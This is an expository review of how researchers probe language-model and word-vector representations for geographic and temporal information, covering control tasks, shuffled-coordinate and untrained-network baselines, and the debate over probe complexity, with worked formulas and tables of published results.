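# Baselines and confounds in claims that text representations encode world structure

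## Reading maps and timelines out of text representations

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector. A *text representation* is the vector that a model trained on text assigns to a word, name or passage. These vectors carry geographical information, and a simple formula can often estimate a city's rough location from the vector for its name. Researchers showed this for American cities as early as 2009, and later work extended it to time by estimating the year of a person's death from the person's name.

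Researchers disagree about what this success means. Some conclude that a model trained only on text has built something like a map and a timeline. Others reply that texts about neighboring cities share a lot of vocabulary, so the region could also be predicted from a vector that recorded only vocabulary. Both sides can accept the same scores, because they disagree about how much of a good score the test itself can produce.

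### Static and contextual vectors

Static word vectors are the older kind of text representation. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a corpus (a large collection of text). GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText are widely used methods for producing these vectors, which often have 300 numbers each. *Washington* has the same vector whether it refers to the state, the capital or the president. Researchers can represent a name of several words by averaging the vectors of those words.

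Contextual representations come from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a fixed starting vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so *Washington* after *George* ends up with a different vector from *Washington* after *Seattle*. Researchers can record the vector at any layer, which is called an activation. Most place names span several tokens, so studies usually take the activation at the last one, where the model has processed the whole name.

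### The procedure, step by step

To test for latitude and longitude, a researcher starts with a list of places whose coordinates are known, runs each name through the model, and saves one vector per name. The vectors form a table $A$ with $n$ rows (places) and $d$ columns (numbers per vector), and the true coordinates form a second table $Y$. The researcher sets some places aside as a test set and uses the rest to train a *probe*, a small, usually linear model that predicts the property from the text representation. The language model stays frozen. The researcher then scores the probe's predictions for the test places against their true coordinates.

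The usual probe is ridge regression, which picks the table of coefficients $W$ by

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y .$$

The first term is the squared error on the training places. The second penalizes large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because $d$ is large (4,096 to 8,192 for the models discussed below), and a probe with thousands of coefficients can fit chance patterns in the training data. Researchers often choose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they predict every training item from a probe fitted on all the others, and they keep the value with the smallest error. Ridge regression has an algebraic shortcut for computing these errors without refitting the probe thousands of times. Predictions for new places are $\hat{Y} = A\hat{W}$.

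The standard score is $R^2$, the share of a target's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} ,$$

where $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction for it and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true values. Five cities are enough to see how it behaves (latitudes rounded, predictions invented):

| City | True latitude | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean (30) |
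| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 1 | 11 | 100 | 841 |
| Mumbai | 19 | 14 | 25 | 121 |
| Cairo | 30 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| Madrid | 40 | 46 | 36 | 100 |
| Oslo | 60 | 50 | 100 | 900 |
| Sum | | | 270 | 1,962 |

Here $R^2 = 1 - 270/1962 = 0.86$. Guessing 30 for every city would score 0. Placing every city 30 degrees too far north would score −1.29, even though the order and spacing would be perfect. Using only whether a city lies in the tropics, and guessing the average of its group (10 for Singapore and Mumbai, 43.3 for the other three), would still score 0.68.

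### From newspapers to word vectors

The early work did not use a probe. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) took 50 large US cities and samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They applied latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, even if they never share a paragraph. They then computed the similarity of every pair of cities and applied multidimensional scaling to the resulting 50-by-50 table. This procedure places points on a plane so that similar items sit close together.

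The method used no coordinates, yet the two axes of the plane correlated modestly with longitude and latitude. For the *Wall Street Journal*, the first axis correlated with longitude at 0.61 and the second with latitude at 0.32. The other two newspapers gave about 0.3 for longitude and 0.40 to 0.44 for latitude. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 37% of the variance in longitude. Louwerse and Zwaan also concede that the method cannot tell a correct layout from one with north and south swapped.

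They also worried about a confound. Newspaper stories often open with the city and then the state, so a shared "Tennessee" could by itself make Memphis and Nashville look close together. They therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion-word collection, counting only how often two city names fell within four or five words of each other, and got correlations of 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. For comparison, 28 Memphis undergraduates marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet, and their averaged placements correlated with the true positions at above 0.8 on both axes.

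With regression, researchers supply the correct answers for some of the items. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained logistic regressions to predict hundreds of facts recorded in FreeBase, a public database, from 1,000-number Word2Vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They trained on 60 percent of the items and kept 20 percent for the final test. The regressions predicted location better than any other group of numeric facts about countries. Distances between predicted positions correlated with true distances at 0.88 for the test cities and 0.49 for the test countries. Similarities between the raw vectors correlated more weakly with true distance, at −0.45 for cities and −0.36 for countries. These correlations are negative because nearer places have more similar vectors.

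Gupta and colleagues' regression predicted international telephone codes well, since these follow world regions (codes starting with 2 are mostly African), but it did worse than guessing the mean on ISO numeric country codes, which run roughly alphabetically. A regression can therefore score well on a number that little is written about, provided the number follows region. The location errors also had a cultural slant. The model put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are.

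Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, used what amounts to ridge regression to map word vectors to points on a globe. They trained on 124 cities, chosen to cover the globe evenly, and tested on 316 others. The best vectors, again from latent semantic analysis, missed by 1,437 km on average, and fastText vectors by 1,686 km. Vectors of random numbers missed by about 10,000 km, the same as placing cities at random. Konkol and colleagues concluded that word vectors capture "nontrivial knowledge about the world". Many of the worst misses were cities whose names usually refer to something else in text, such as Kobe (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the chancellor).

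### Gurnee and Tegmark's map

The study that made the claim famous is Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Its authors applied the same kind of probe to Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They objected that earlier work had covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. (That is a poor description of Gupta and colleagues, whom they cite.) The new datasets were certainly bigger and more varied. The table gives their sizes and the $R^2$ of linear probes on test items, at a layer 60 percent of the way through each model:

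| Dataset | Items | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
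| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The world places come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and include towns, lakes and buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any whose English Wikipedia page had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, reasoning that a model was unlikely to have learned about them. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, and the list includes at most the 350 most famous from each decade. The headlines are from the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020. To stop answers leaking from training to test items, Gurnee and Tegmark put all works by the same creator on the same side of the split, and did the same with New York locations that belong to one complex.

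For each name, they took the activation at the last token and fitted a ridge probe at each layer. The score rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, scored almost the same as the ridge probe (0.926 against 0.911 for world places with the largest model) and sometimes worse, which they take as strong evidence that the information has a linear form. Asking for the latitude and longitude in a prompt before the name made little difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it by less.

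Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replicated the published results with newly extracted activations from Llama-2-7B, scoring 0.87 for world coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, both within a hundredth of the original values. Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, reached 0.74 and 0.70. On a subset of 5,984 test places, half of Llama-2-7B's predictions fell within about 760 km of the true location. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would score.

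Gurnee and Tegmark interpret their results more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of the 2023 version, they claim that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Barenholtz quotes a milder phrase from the 2024 publication, "the basic ingredients of a world model". In the discussion, Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, but say they have not shown, that these representations underlie a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction. They also note that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses the information the probe reads, which is partly why they looked for individual neurons sensitive to space and time.

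Soon afterwards, in the newsletter *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder (2023) called the result "a pretty cool finding" but pointed to a decade of earlier work on geography in word vectors and smaller models, and argued that such studies should draw their baselines from it. Without a baseline, 0.911 is hard to interpret. It is far above 0, but 0 is the score of a predictor with no information, and no one in the dispute thinks text representations contain none.

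### Information, and information laid out as a map

A high $R^2$ shows that a text representation contains information that predicts position, but not that this information is organized as a map. Much of the argument since 2023 has been about this distinction.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves give the clearest example of how a probe can produce a map that the vectors don't encode. Suppose the vectors contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, and nothing else about location. A linear probe can then assign a latitude of about 46 to the France feature, about 0 to the Kenya feature, and so on. Every test place lands at the center of its country, and a plot of the predictions looks like a world map. But the probe learned that France is north of Kenya from the coordinates in its training data, not from the vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to rule this out by keeping whole countries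 out of training, and they describe the outcome as weak evidence in their favor. The same problem can arise with time if the vectors contain a separate feature for each century.

This is also why the 2009 result, despite its low correlations, is evidence about organization in a way that 0.911 is not. Multidimensional scaling was given no coordinates, so any layout it found was already in the similarities. The jump from 0.45 to 0.88 in Gupta and colleagues has two possible explanations. The regression may have supplied the geometry, or the vectors may already have contained a good map, which the regression separated from the hundreds of other things that make two cities' vectors alike or unlike.

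Newer studies differ in which of the two they examine. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) probes layer by layer with a small neural network instead of a linear probe, to measure how much location information a geography-tuned model holds in any form. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) uses only a model's output vectors, without a trained probe. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) studies the layout by fitting curves and surfaces to Llama-2-7B's activations for the US places and the songs, films and books that Gurnee and Tegmark collected.

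Even the more modest finding, that the representations contain this information, depends on where the probe's score came from, because every part of the procedure can contribute to the score without any knowledge of where things are or when they happened. Names can reveal location directly. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province attached, and reworded forms like "Iowa's Dallas County" still name the state. How often a name appears in text can also hint at place and date, since fame is unevenly spread over countries and centuries and English Wikipedia leans towards the English-speaking world. The vectors also carry word associations, and static word vectors, which carry little else, already account for about half the variance in the same coordinates. The probe has thousands of coefficients it can use to memorize training examples, and a random split leaves most test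 places with close neighbors in the training set. $R^2$ on a world map depends mostly on getting the continent and country right, much as knowing which cities were tropical was enough for 0.68 in the five-city example.

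## How much a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a trained model, so some of its correct answers may come from its own training and not from the text representations. Suppose each of 1,000 cities had its own random vector. The vectors would only distinguish the cities from one another, but a flexible enough probe could still memorize each city's coordinates, such as latitude 48.9 and longitude 2.4 for Paris. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

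Linear probes can do this too. Take 80 training cities, each with a vector of 300 numbers. To predict latitude, the probe has 300 coefficients to choose and only 80 equations to satisfy, one per city. Unless some of the 80 vectors are exact combinations of others, infinitely many choices work. The one with the smallest coefficients is

$$W = A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1} Y .$$

Multiplying by $A$ gives $AW = Y$ for any $Y$. If a researcher shuffles the latitudes, so that Oslo gets Nairobi's and Nairobi gets Lima's, an unpenalized probe still fits the training cities with an $R^2$ of 1.

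The difference shows up only on held-out cities. If the vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected $R^2$ on new cities after shuffling is about $-80/(300-80-1)$, or −0.37. This is worse than guessing the mean, because the noise the probe fitted adds error to its predictions.

Gurnee and Tegmark's world map differs in having about 30,000 training places and 4,096 numbers per vector for the smallest Llama-2 model. With more places than coefficients, a probe can't fit shuffled latitudes exactly. An unpenalized probe would still reach a training $R^2$ of about 4,096/30,000, or 0.14, and about 0.27 with the largest model's 8,192 numbers. On new places, these probes would score about −0.16 and −0.38, and a well-chosen ridge penalty would pull both scores towards 0. Chance fitting therefore can't explain a held-out score of 0.88 or 0.91.

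Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a probe's thousands of coefficients make "substantial memorization" possible. This worry is fair if it means that the probe can memorize a position for each country, because those positions also help predict where test places in the same countries are.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure a probe's memorization through its held-out scores. They used part-of-speech tagging, a standard grammar task in which the probe takes the vector for a word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. To build the *control task*, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawing common tags more often. If *dog* was tagged as an adverb, it kept that tag in every sentence. These tags carry no grammatical information, so the probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and recalling its arbitrary tag.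 Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorizes the tags also does well on the test.

They then defined *selectivity* as a probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}} .$$

The vectors came from the first layer of ELMo, a contextual language model from 2018, and the probes trained on about 40,000 sentences. Accuracies are percentages:

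| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it learns the arbitrary tags almost as well as the real ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a point and nearly quadruples its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on arbitrary ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular way to limit one, did not reliably help.

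Hewitt and Liang also found that linear and nonlinear probes make different mistakes. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe tended to tag *Systems* as a plural proper noun, although it is part of one company's name. They hypothesize that the nonlinear probe detects signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combines them. If so, the vector need not have encoded the combined category "plural proper noun".

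But simple probes are not always enough. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. Even after they tuned both probes for selectivity, a two-layer nonlinear probe scored 92.8 and the simplest type scored 91.0. They conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

Selectivity also depends on the representation being probed. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in their results gives the control scores. The same linear probe recovers 71.2% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% from a version with random, untrained weights in place of the contextual layers. The random tags are easiest to learn when the word is easiest to identify from its vector, and an untrained network largely preserves that information. The same probe can therefore have different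 selectivity on two models because one preserves less information about word identity.

Hewitt and Liang use this to question the familiar ranking of ELMo's first layer above its second. The first layer is 0.6 points higher in accuracy but 5.4 points lower in selectivity, so its lead in accuracy may come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

### Shuffled coordinates

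Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, applied the idea to geography. They put the names of 3,527 cities, each with at least 100,000 inhabitants, into short sentences such as "He lives in X". They recorded vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all transformers from 2018 and 2019, and used Word2Vec for comparison. Their linear probe was a Lasso regression, whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Their nonlinear probe had one hidden layer of 100 units. They trained both probes on a random 80% of the cities.

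For the control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, retrained the probe, and averaged the error over ten such shuffles. They scored each probe by its *error reduction*:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on true coordinates}}{\text{error on shuffled coordinates}} .$$

A value of 1 means no error, 0 means no improvement over shuffled answers, and a negative value means the probe did worse on the true answers. Errors for the cities are average distances in kilometers:

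| Vectors | Linear: true / shuffled | Error reduction | Nonlinear: true / shuffled | Error reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2Vec | 3,447 / 6,870 | 0.498 | 2,612 / 7,825 | 0.666 |
| BERT | 3,780 / 6,920 | 0.454 | 4,195 / 8,057 | 0.479 |
| BERT, large | 3,077 / 6,911 | 0.555 | 3,315 / 7,997 | 0.585 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 / 7,070 | 0.364 | 4,613 / 8,011 | 0.424 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 / 6,894 | 0.398 | 4,278 / 8,007 | 0.466 |
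| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 / 6,903 | 0.466 | 3,876 / 8,029 | 0.517 |

Every probe did far better on true coordinates than on shuffled ones, so all of these vectors contain some geographic information. But the average error was thousands of kilometers. Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as fairly accurate by continent but not precise, and call the models' geographic knowledge limited. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the small ones with both probes. Gurnee and Tegmark later suggested that model size explains this result, since the largest model in the comparison had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2.

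The table also shows a weakness in the score. For all five transformers, the nonlinear probe has the higher error reduction even though its predictions are farther from the true cities. With BERT, its error is 4,195 km and its score is 0.479, compared with 3,780 km and 0.454 for the linear probe. This happens because the score divides by the control error, which is about 1,000 km higher for the nonlinear probe. With nothing to learn, the linear probe probably predicts much the same central point for every city, while the nonlinear probe fits the noise and its predictions scatter. Error reduction is therefore a poor way to choose between probes, but it works better for comparing models under a single probe, where the control errors are nearly constant.

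Shuffled coordinates also test less than Hewitt and Liang's random tags did. In their experiment, the same words reappeared in the test sentences, so a probe could get answers right by memorizing each word's tag. Test cities are new to the probe, and memorizing other cities' random coordinates doesn't help it place them. The control error is therefore roughly that of an uninformed guess. Held-out $R^2$ already includes a similar comparison, since a score of zero means the probe does no better than guessing the mean (though it uses squared errors, so the two scales don't match). For a study that reports held-out $R^2$, shuffling adds little beyond confirming that nothing has leaked from training to test items.

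### Shortcuts that survive the shuffle

Shuffling the coordinates breaks every link between vectors and places, including any shortcut. A representation that encodes only each place's country would pass this control with almost the highest possible selectivity, although it contains no map. Barenholtz calculated that predicting every place in Gurnee and Tegmark's data to be at its country's average position gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. After a shuffle, every country's average moves towards the world average and the score falls to about 0.

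Shuffling the coordinates also removes what a probe can learn from names. A probe trained on the true coordinates can learn that a name starting with "Iowa's" belongs near 42 degrees north. Once Iowa's counties have been given coordinates from Peru, Norway and Japan, the word no longer predicts the location. We would therefore expect a large gap between the true and shuffled scores whether the representations encode a map, a list of countries, or a few giveaway words.

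A control that can detect a shortcut has to leave the shortcut in place and randomize everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built one in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, for a question unrelated to geography. They had two language models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and saved the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then copied each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe had to predict from the activation alone whether that answer would be right.

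Position was the nuisance variable because activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning an activation came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two sets of control probes. For the first, they gave every position one fixed random label, following Hewitt and Liang. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its true success rate but the labels were no longer tied to particular questions.

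Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe averaged 0.836, the random-label control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. The within-position control is the better measure of the shortcut because it preserves position's real influence, which is small, whereas the random-label control makes the labels depend entirely on position. The real probe beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models, although on one task the margin was only 0.042.

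The design carries over easily to maps. A researcher would shuffle coordinates only among places in the same country, so that each country keeps the same set of coordinates and a control probe can still learn its center. Anything the real probe achieves beyond the control must then come from something other than country membership. Overall $R^2$ would be insensitive to this difference, because on Barenholtz's figures only 3 to 4% of the variance is within countries. A within-country score would be more informative. For historical figures, the equivalent is to shuffle years of death within each century.

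### Larger probes and smaller ones

Another way to find out how much the probe contributes is to change its size and see whether the score changes. Gurnee and Tegmark tried both larger and smaller probes.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" compares a linear probe with a nonlinear probe that has 256 hidden units. On vectors from the smallest Llama-2 model, the linear probe has 8,192 coefficients for latitude and longitude together, while the nonlinear probe has more than a million. For that model, the nonlinear probe scored higher than the linear one on world places (0.897 versus 0.881) but lower on four of the six datasets. The score fell from 0.788 to 0.746 for songs, films and books, and from 0.564 to 0.467 for news headlines, which looks like overfitting. With the two larger models, the extra capacity mostly made little difference.

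A linear probe can therefore recover nearly all the location information that a moderately flexible probe can. But a representation made only of separate country features would give the same result.

Gurnee and Tegmark made their probes smaller by fitting them only to the $k$ largest principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. These probes had 100 to 1,000 times fewer coefficients. As $k$ grew, the rank correlation between predicted and true values (which depends only on their order) rose much faster than $R^2$. Gurnee and Tegmark interpreted this gap as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. On their account, the information is prominent enough to appear in the top dozen components, and the probe needs the additional ones to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. They also noticed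 that the first several components mainly separate types of item, such as towns from natural features, which would explain why a probe needs more than a few.

The gap also has more mundane explanations. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.64, so some of the distance between the curves comes from the difference between the two measures. Coarse grouping can also produce a high rank correlation. For the five cities in the earlier example, predictions based only on which cities are tropical had an $R^2$ of 0.68 and a rank correlation of 0.87. If the top components sort places by continent, they would produce a high rank correlation early on without any finer coordinate system.

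A probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 inputs per item and a probe on GloVe vectors has 300, which could by itself give the transformer an advantage. To test this, Barenholtz reduced each transformer's activations to 300 principal components, computed from the training items only, and fitted the probes again. Llama-2-7B fell from 0.88 on both coordinates to 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.76 on year of death. Pythia-2.8B lost similar amounts. GloVe scored 0.47 and 0.53 on the coordinates and 0.50 on year of death, so nearly all of the transformers' lead remains when the probes are the same size.

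The reduction lost some fine detail. Among places in the same country, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted and true latitudes fell from an already low 0.35 to 0.29. Evidently, some of the information about position within a country lies outside the activations' 300 most prominent directions, and only a larger probe can detect it.

### Whether a probe should be simple

All of these checks rest on the premise that a small probe is more trustworthy than a large one, which some researchers reject. Belinkov (2021) reviews the dispute in *Probing Classifiers*. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that a probe is a tool for estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. A weak probe underestimates this quantity, so researchers should use the most complex probe they can. On this view, a researcher who limits the probe to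 improve selectivity knowingly gets a worse estimate.

The argument is strongest when a probe fails, because a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing. In the table above, for example, anyone who used only the linear probe would have underrated the geographical information in the Word2Vec vectors. Their average error falls from 3,447 km with the linear probe to 2,612 km with the nonlinear one, which moves Word2Vec from second place, behind the large BERT model, to first.

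Mutual information is too weak a standard for claims about maps, though, because those claims concern how the information is laid out, which mutual information does not measure. A model computes its activation from the name, so the activation cannot carry more information about the location than the name does. If every name on the list is unambiguous, the name alone determines the place, and a sufficiently powerful probe with a large enough gazetteer could recover the coordinates from the spelling. Measured by mutual information, a plain list of names would do at least as well as any language model.

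Pimentel and colleagues did propose a comparison of their own, which they call a control function. It transforms the vector, and the researcher measures how much information about the property the transformation removes:

$$\text{gain} = I(\text{property}; \text{vector}) - I(\text{property}; c(\text{vector})) ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $c$ is the control function. They presented it as a better criterion than the control task. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz, also in 2020, found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. The practical stakes of this dispute are therefore smaller than its terms suggest.

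More recent work gives further reason to distrust very flexible probes. Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied a related method that matches a network's states to the steps of a hypothesized algorithm. They found that a complex enough matching function can fit the algorithm even to a network with random weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites this result and distinguishes a property that a representation encodes from one that a probe can merely compute from it. The survey recommends control-task baselines and the least expressive probe that works.

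In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed addressing this problem by scoring the probe's accuracy and complexity together as a *description length*. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors for all the places, but only the sender has the coordinates. The sender transmits the coordinates in batches, and after each batch both retrain the same probe on everything sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next batch, the fewer bits the sender needs to correct the predictions. The description length is the total number of bits sent. It is short if the probe can learn the property from a few examples, and the vectors don't shorten it if the coordinates are shuffled.

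Applied to places, this method could distinguish two cases that a single $R^2$ from a probe trained on 30,000 places can't. If the vectors contain one direction for north–south and another for east–west, the probe needs relatively few places to fix the scale, and its predictions then extend to countries missing from its training data. If the vectors contain only a separate feature for each country, the probe needs at least one training place from every country, and the sender needs nearly as many bits for the first place in each country as it would without the probe. The difference would be less clear in practice, because even if the vectors contain a perfect map, the probe has to find the right two directions among thousands.

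## Random vectors and untrained networks as baselines

Shuffling the coordinates tests the probe. A researcher can test the vectors instead by keeping the same places, coordinates and probe, and replacing the language model's vectors with ones that contain nothing learned from text. Researchers usually call this a "random baseline", but they use the term for at least three different replacements, which preserve very different amounts of information.

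The most drastic swap gives each place its own random vector. The vectors for "Iowa's Dallas County" and "Iowa's Polk County" are then unrelated, so training a probe on one county doesn't help it locate the other. Held-out $R^2$ should be zero or somewhat below, by the same arithmetic as for shuffled coordinates. A clearly positive score would mean that answers had leaked from training to test items.

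A milder replacement gives each token a random vector and represents each name by the average of its tokens' vectors. The two Iowa counties then have similar vectors only because their names share two of their three words.

The last option is an untrained network, which has the same architecture as the language model but keeps its random starting weights. The researcher feeds it the names and records activations as usual. The network has learned nothing, but its activations still preserve which tokens a name contains and some of their order, and they reflect any effects of the architecture.

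### Placing a county with random numbers

Suppose each token's random vector has 4,096 numbers and length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so we can treat them as perpendicular. If every word is one token, the two names become

$$v_{\text{Dallas}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(u_{\text{Iowa's}} + u_{\text{Dallas}} + u_{\text{County}}), \qquad v_{\text{Polk}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(u_{\text{Iowa's}} + u_{\text{Polk}} + u_{\text{County}}),$$

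and their cosine similarity is 2/3.

Now train a probe on $n$ counties in Iowa, all at about 42 degrees north, and $n$ in Texas, all at about 30. Dallas County is among the Iowa ones and Polk County is not. The average latitude is 36, so the probe has to add 6 degrees for every Iowa county and subtract 6 for every Texas one. It can credit the 6 degrees to the state's name (call this part $a$) or to the county's own name ($b$). "County" occurs everywhere and gets no credit. The solution with the smallest coefficients minimizes $2a^2 + 2nb^2$ subject to $a + b = 6$, which gives

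$$a = \frac{6n}{n+1} .$$

The token "Polk" is not in the probe's training data, so it adds roughly nothing, and the predicted latitude for Polk County is $36 + a$. This is 39 degrees with one training county per state, 40 with two, and 41.5 with eleven. The true latitude is about 41.7.

The probe in this example learned Iowa's latitude from the training counties. The vectors contain no facts about Iowa and only had to indicate that the names share a word. The same mechanism also causes errors. Because the probe was trained on a "Dallas" in Iowa, it will place Dallas County, Texas, slightly too far north.

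### Why random weights preserve the input

It may seem that a network with random weights should scramble its input beyond recognition, but random matrices are surprisingly gentle. Let $x$ and $y$ be two input vectors, and let $R$ be a matrix with $k$ columns of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{k}\,\|(x-y)R\|^2\right] = \|x-y\|^2 ,$$

and the typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/k}$, or about 2% for $k = 4096$. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to every pair in a large collection at once. The number of dimensions needed to keep all the distances within a given tolerance grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Names that were close because they shared tokens therefore stay close.

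A transformer does more than multiply by one matrix, but its design also helps preserve the input. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the original token vector is still part of the sum in later layers. With random weights, attention tends to spread fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, which mixes a rough average of the name's token vectors into the last position. We therefore expect an untrained transformer to behave much like the random-token baseline, with extra weight on the last token.

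Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) used this property against Gurnee and Tegmark in a section of *Position* headed "Are Neural Networks Born with World Models?" They took the places in the same file that lie in the ten top-ranked football countries, passed them through a small untrained network, and fitted a ridge probe to its activations. The predictions for held-out places formed a recognizable but imperfect map.

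But the network's inputs included the coordinates, halved and with a little noise added. Doubling those inputs would have recovered most locations to within about five degrees. The experiment shows that an untrained network preserves location information in its inputs, which is a good reason not to read too much into a map. An untrained language model would have to rely on the location information in place names, and the experiment doesn't measure how much they contain.

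### How well untrained networks do on grammar

Most of the evidence comes from grammar, where researchers adopted this baseline early. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained networks with untrained ones that read a sentence in both directions. Hewitt and Liang report that the untrained networks did almost as well as the trained ones on part-of-speech tagging. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found that trained sentence encoders gained surprisingly little over random ones on a range of practical tasks.

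Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from an untrained version of ELMo, compared with 97.2% from the trained first layer and 96.6% from the second. Training made more difference on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, where the untrained version scored 79.9% and the trained first and second layers scored 89.7% and 84.5%.

The untrained networks in Hewitt and Liang and in Wieting and Kiela still took trained word vectors as input. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors and randomized only the layers that combine words in context. Such a baseline removes what the network learned about context, but much of what a probe needs for tagging may already be in the word's vector.

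Resetting everything gives a very different result. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared GPT-2 with a copy in which they had randomly reset all the parameters. Accuracies are percentages for a nonlinear probe:

| Task | Always giving the most common answer | Untrained GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 12.6 | 47.9 | 94.0 |
| Type of phrase | 35.7 | 45.2 | 82.1 |
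| Type of named entity | 15.9 | 35.9 | 88.4 |
| Role in the sentence | 33.4 | 53.1 | 84.1 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 78.3 | 78.3 | 87.1 |

The untrained network beats always guessing the most common answer on four of the five tasks, so part of a probe's score doesn't depend on training the network. But the trained network scores much higher on every task except the last. Differences in data and probes account for part of the contrast with ELMo, and the missing word vectors probably account for much of the rest.

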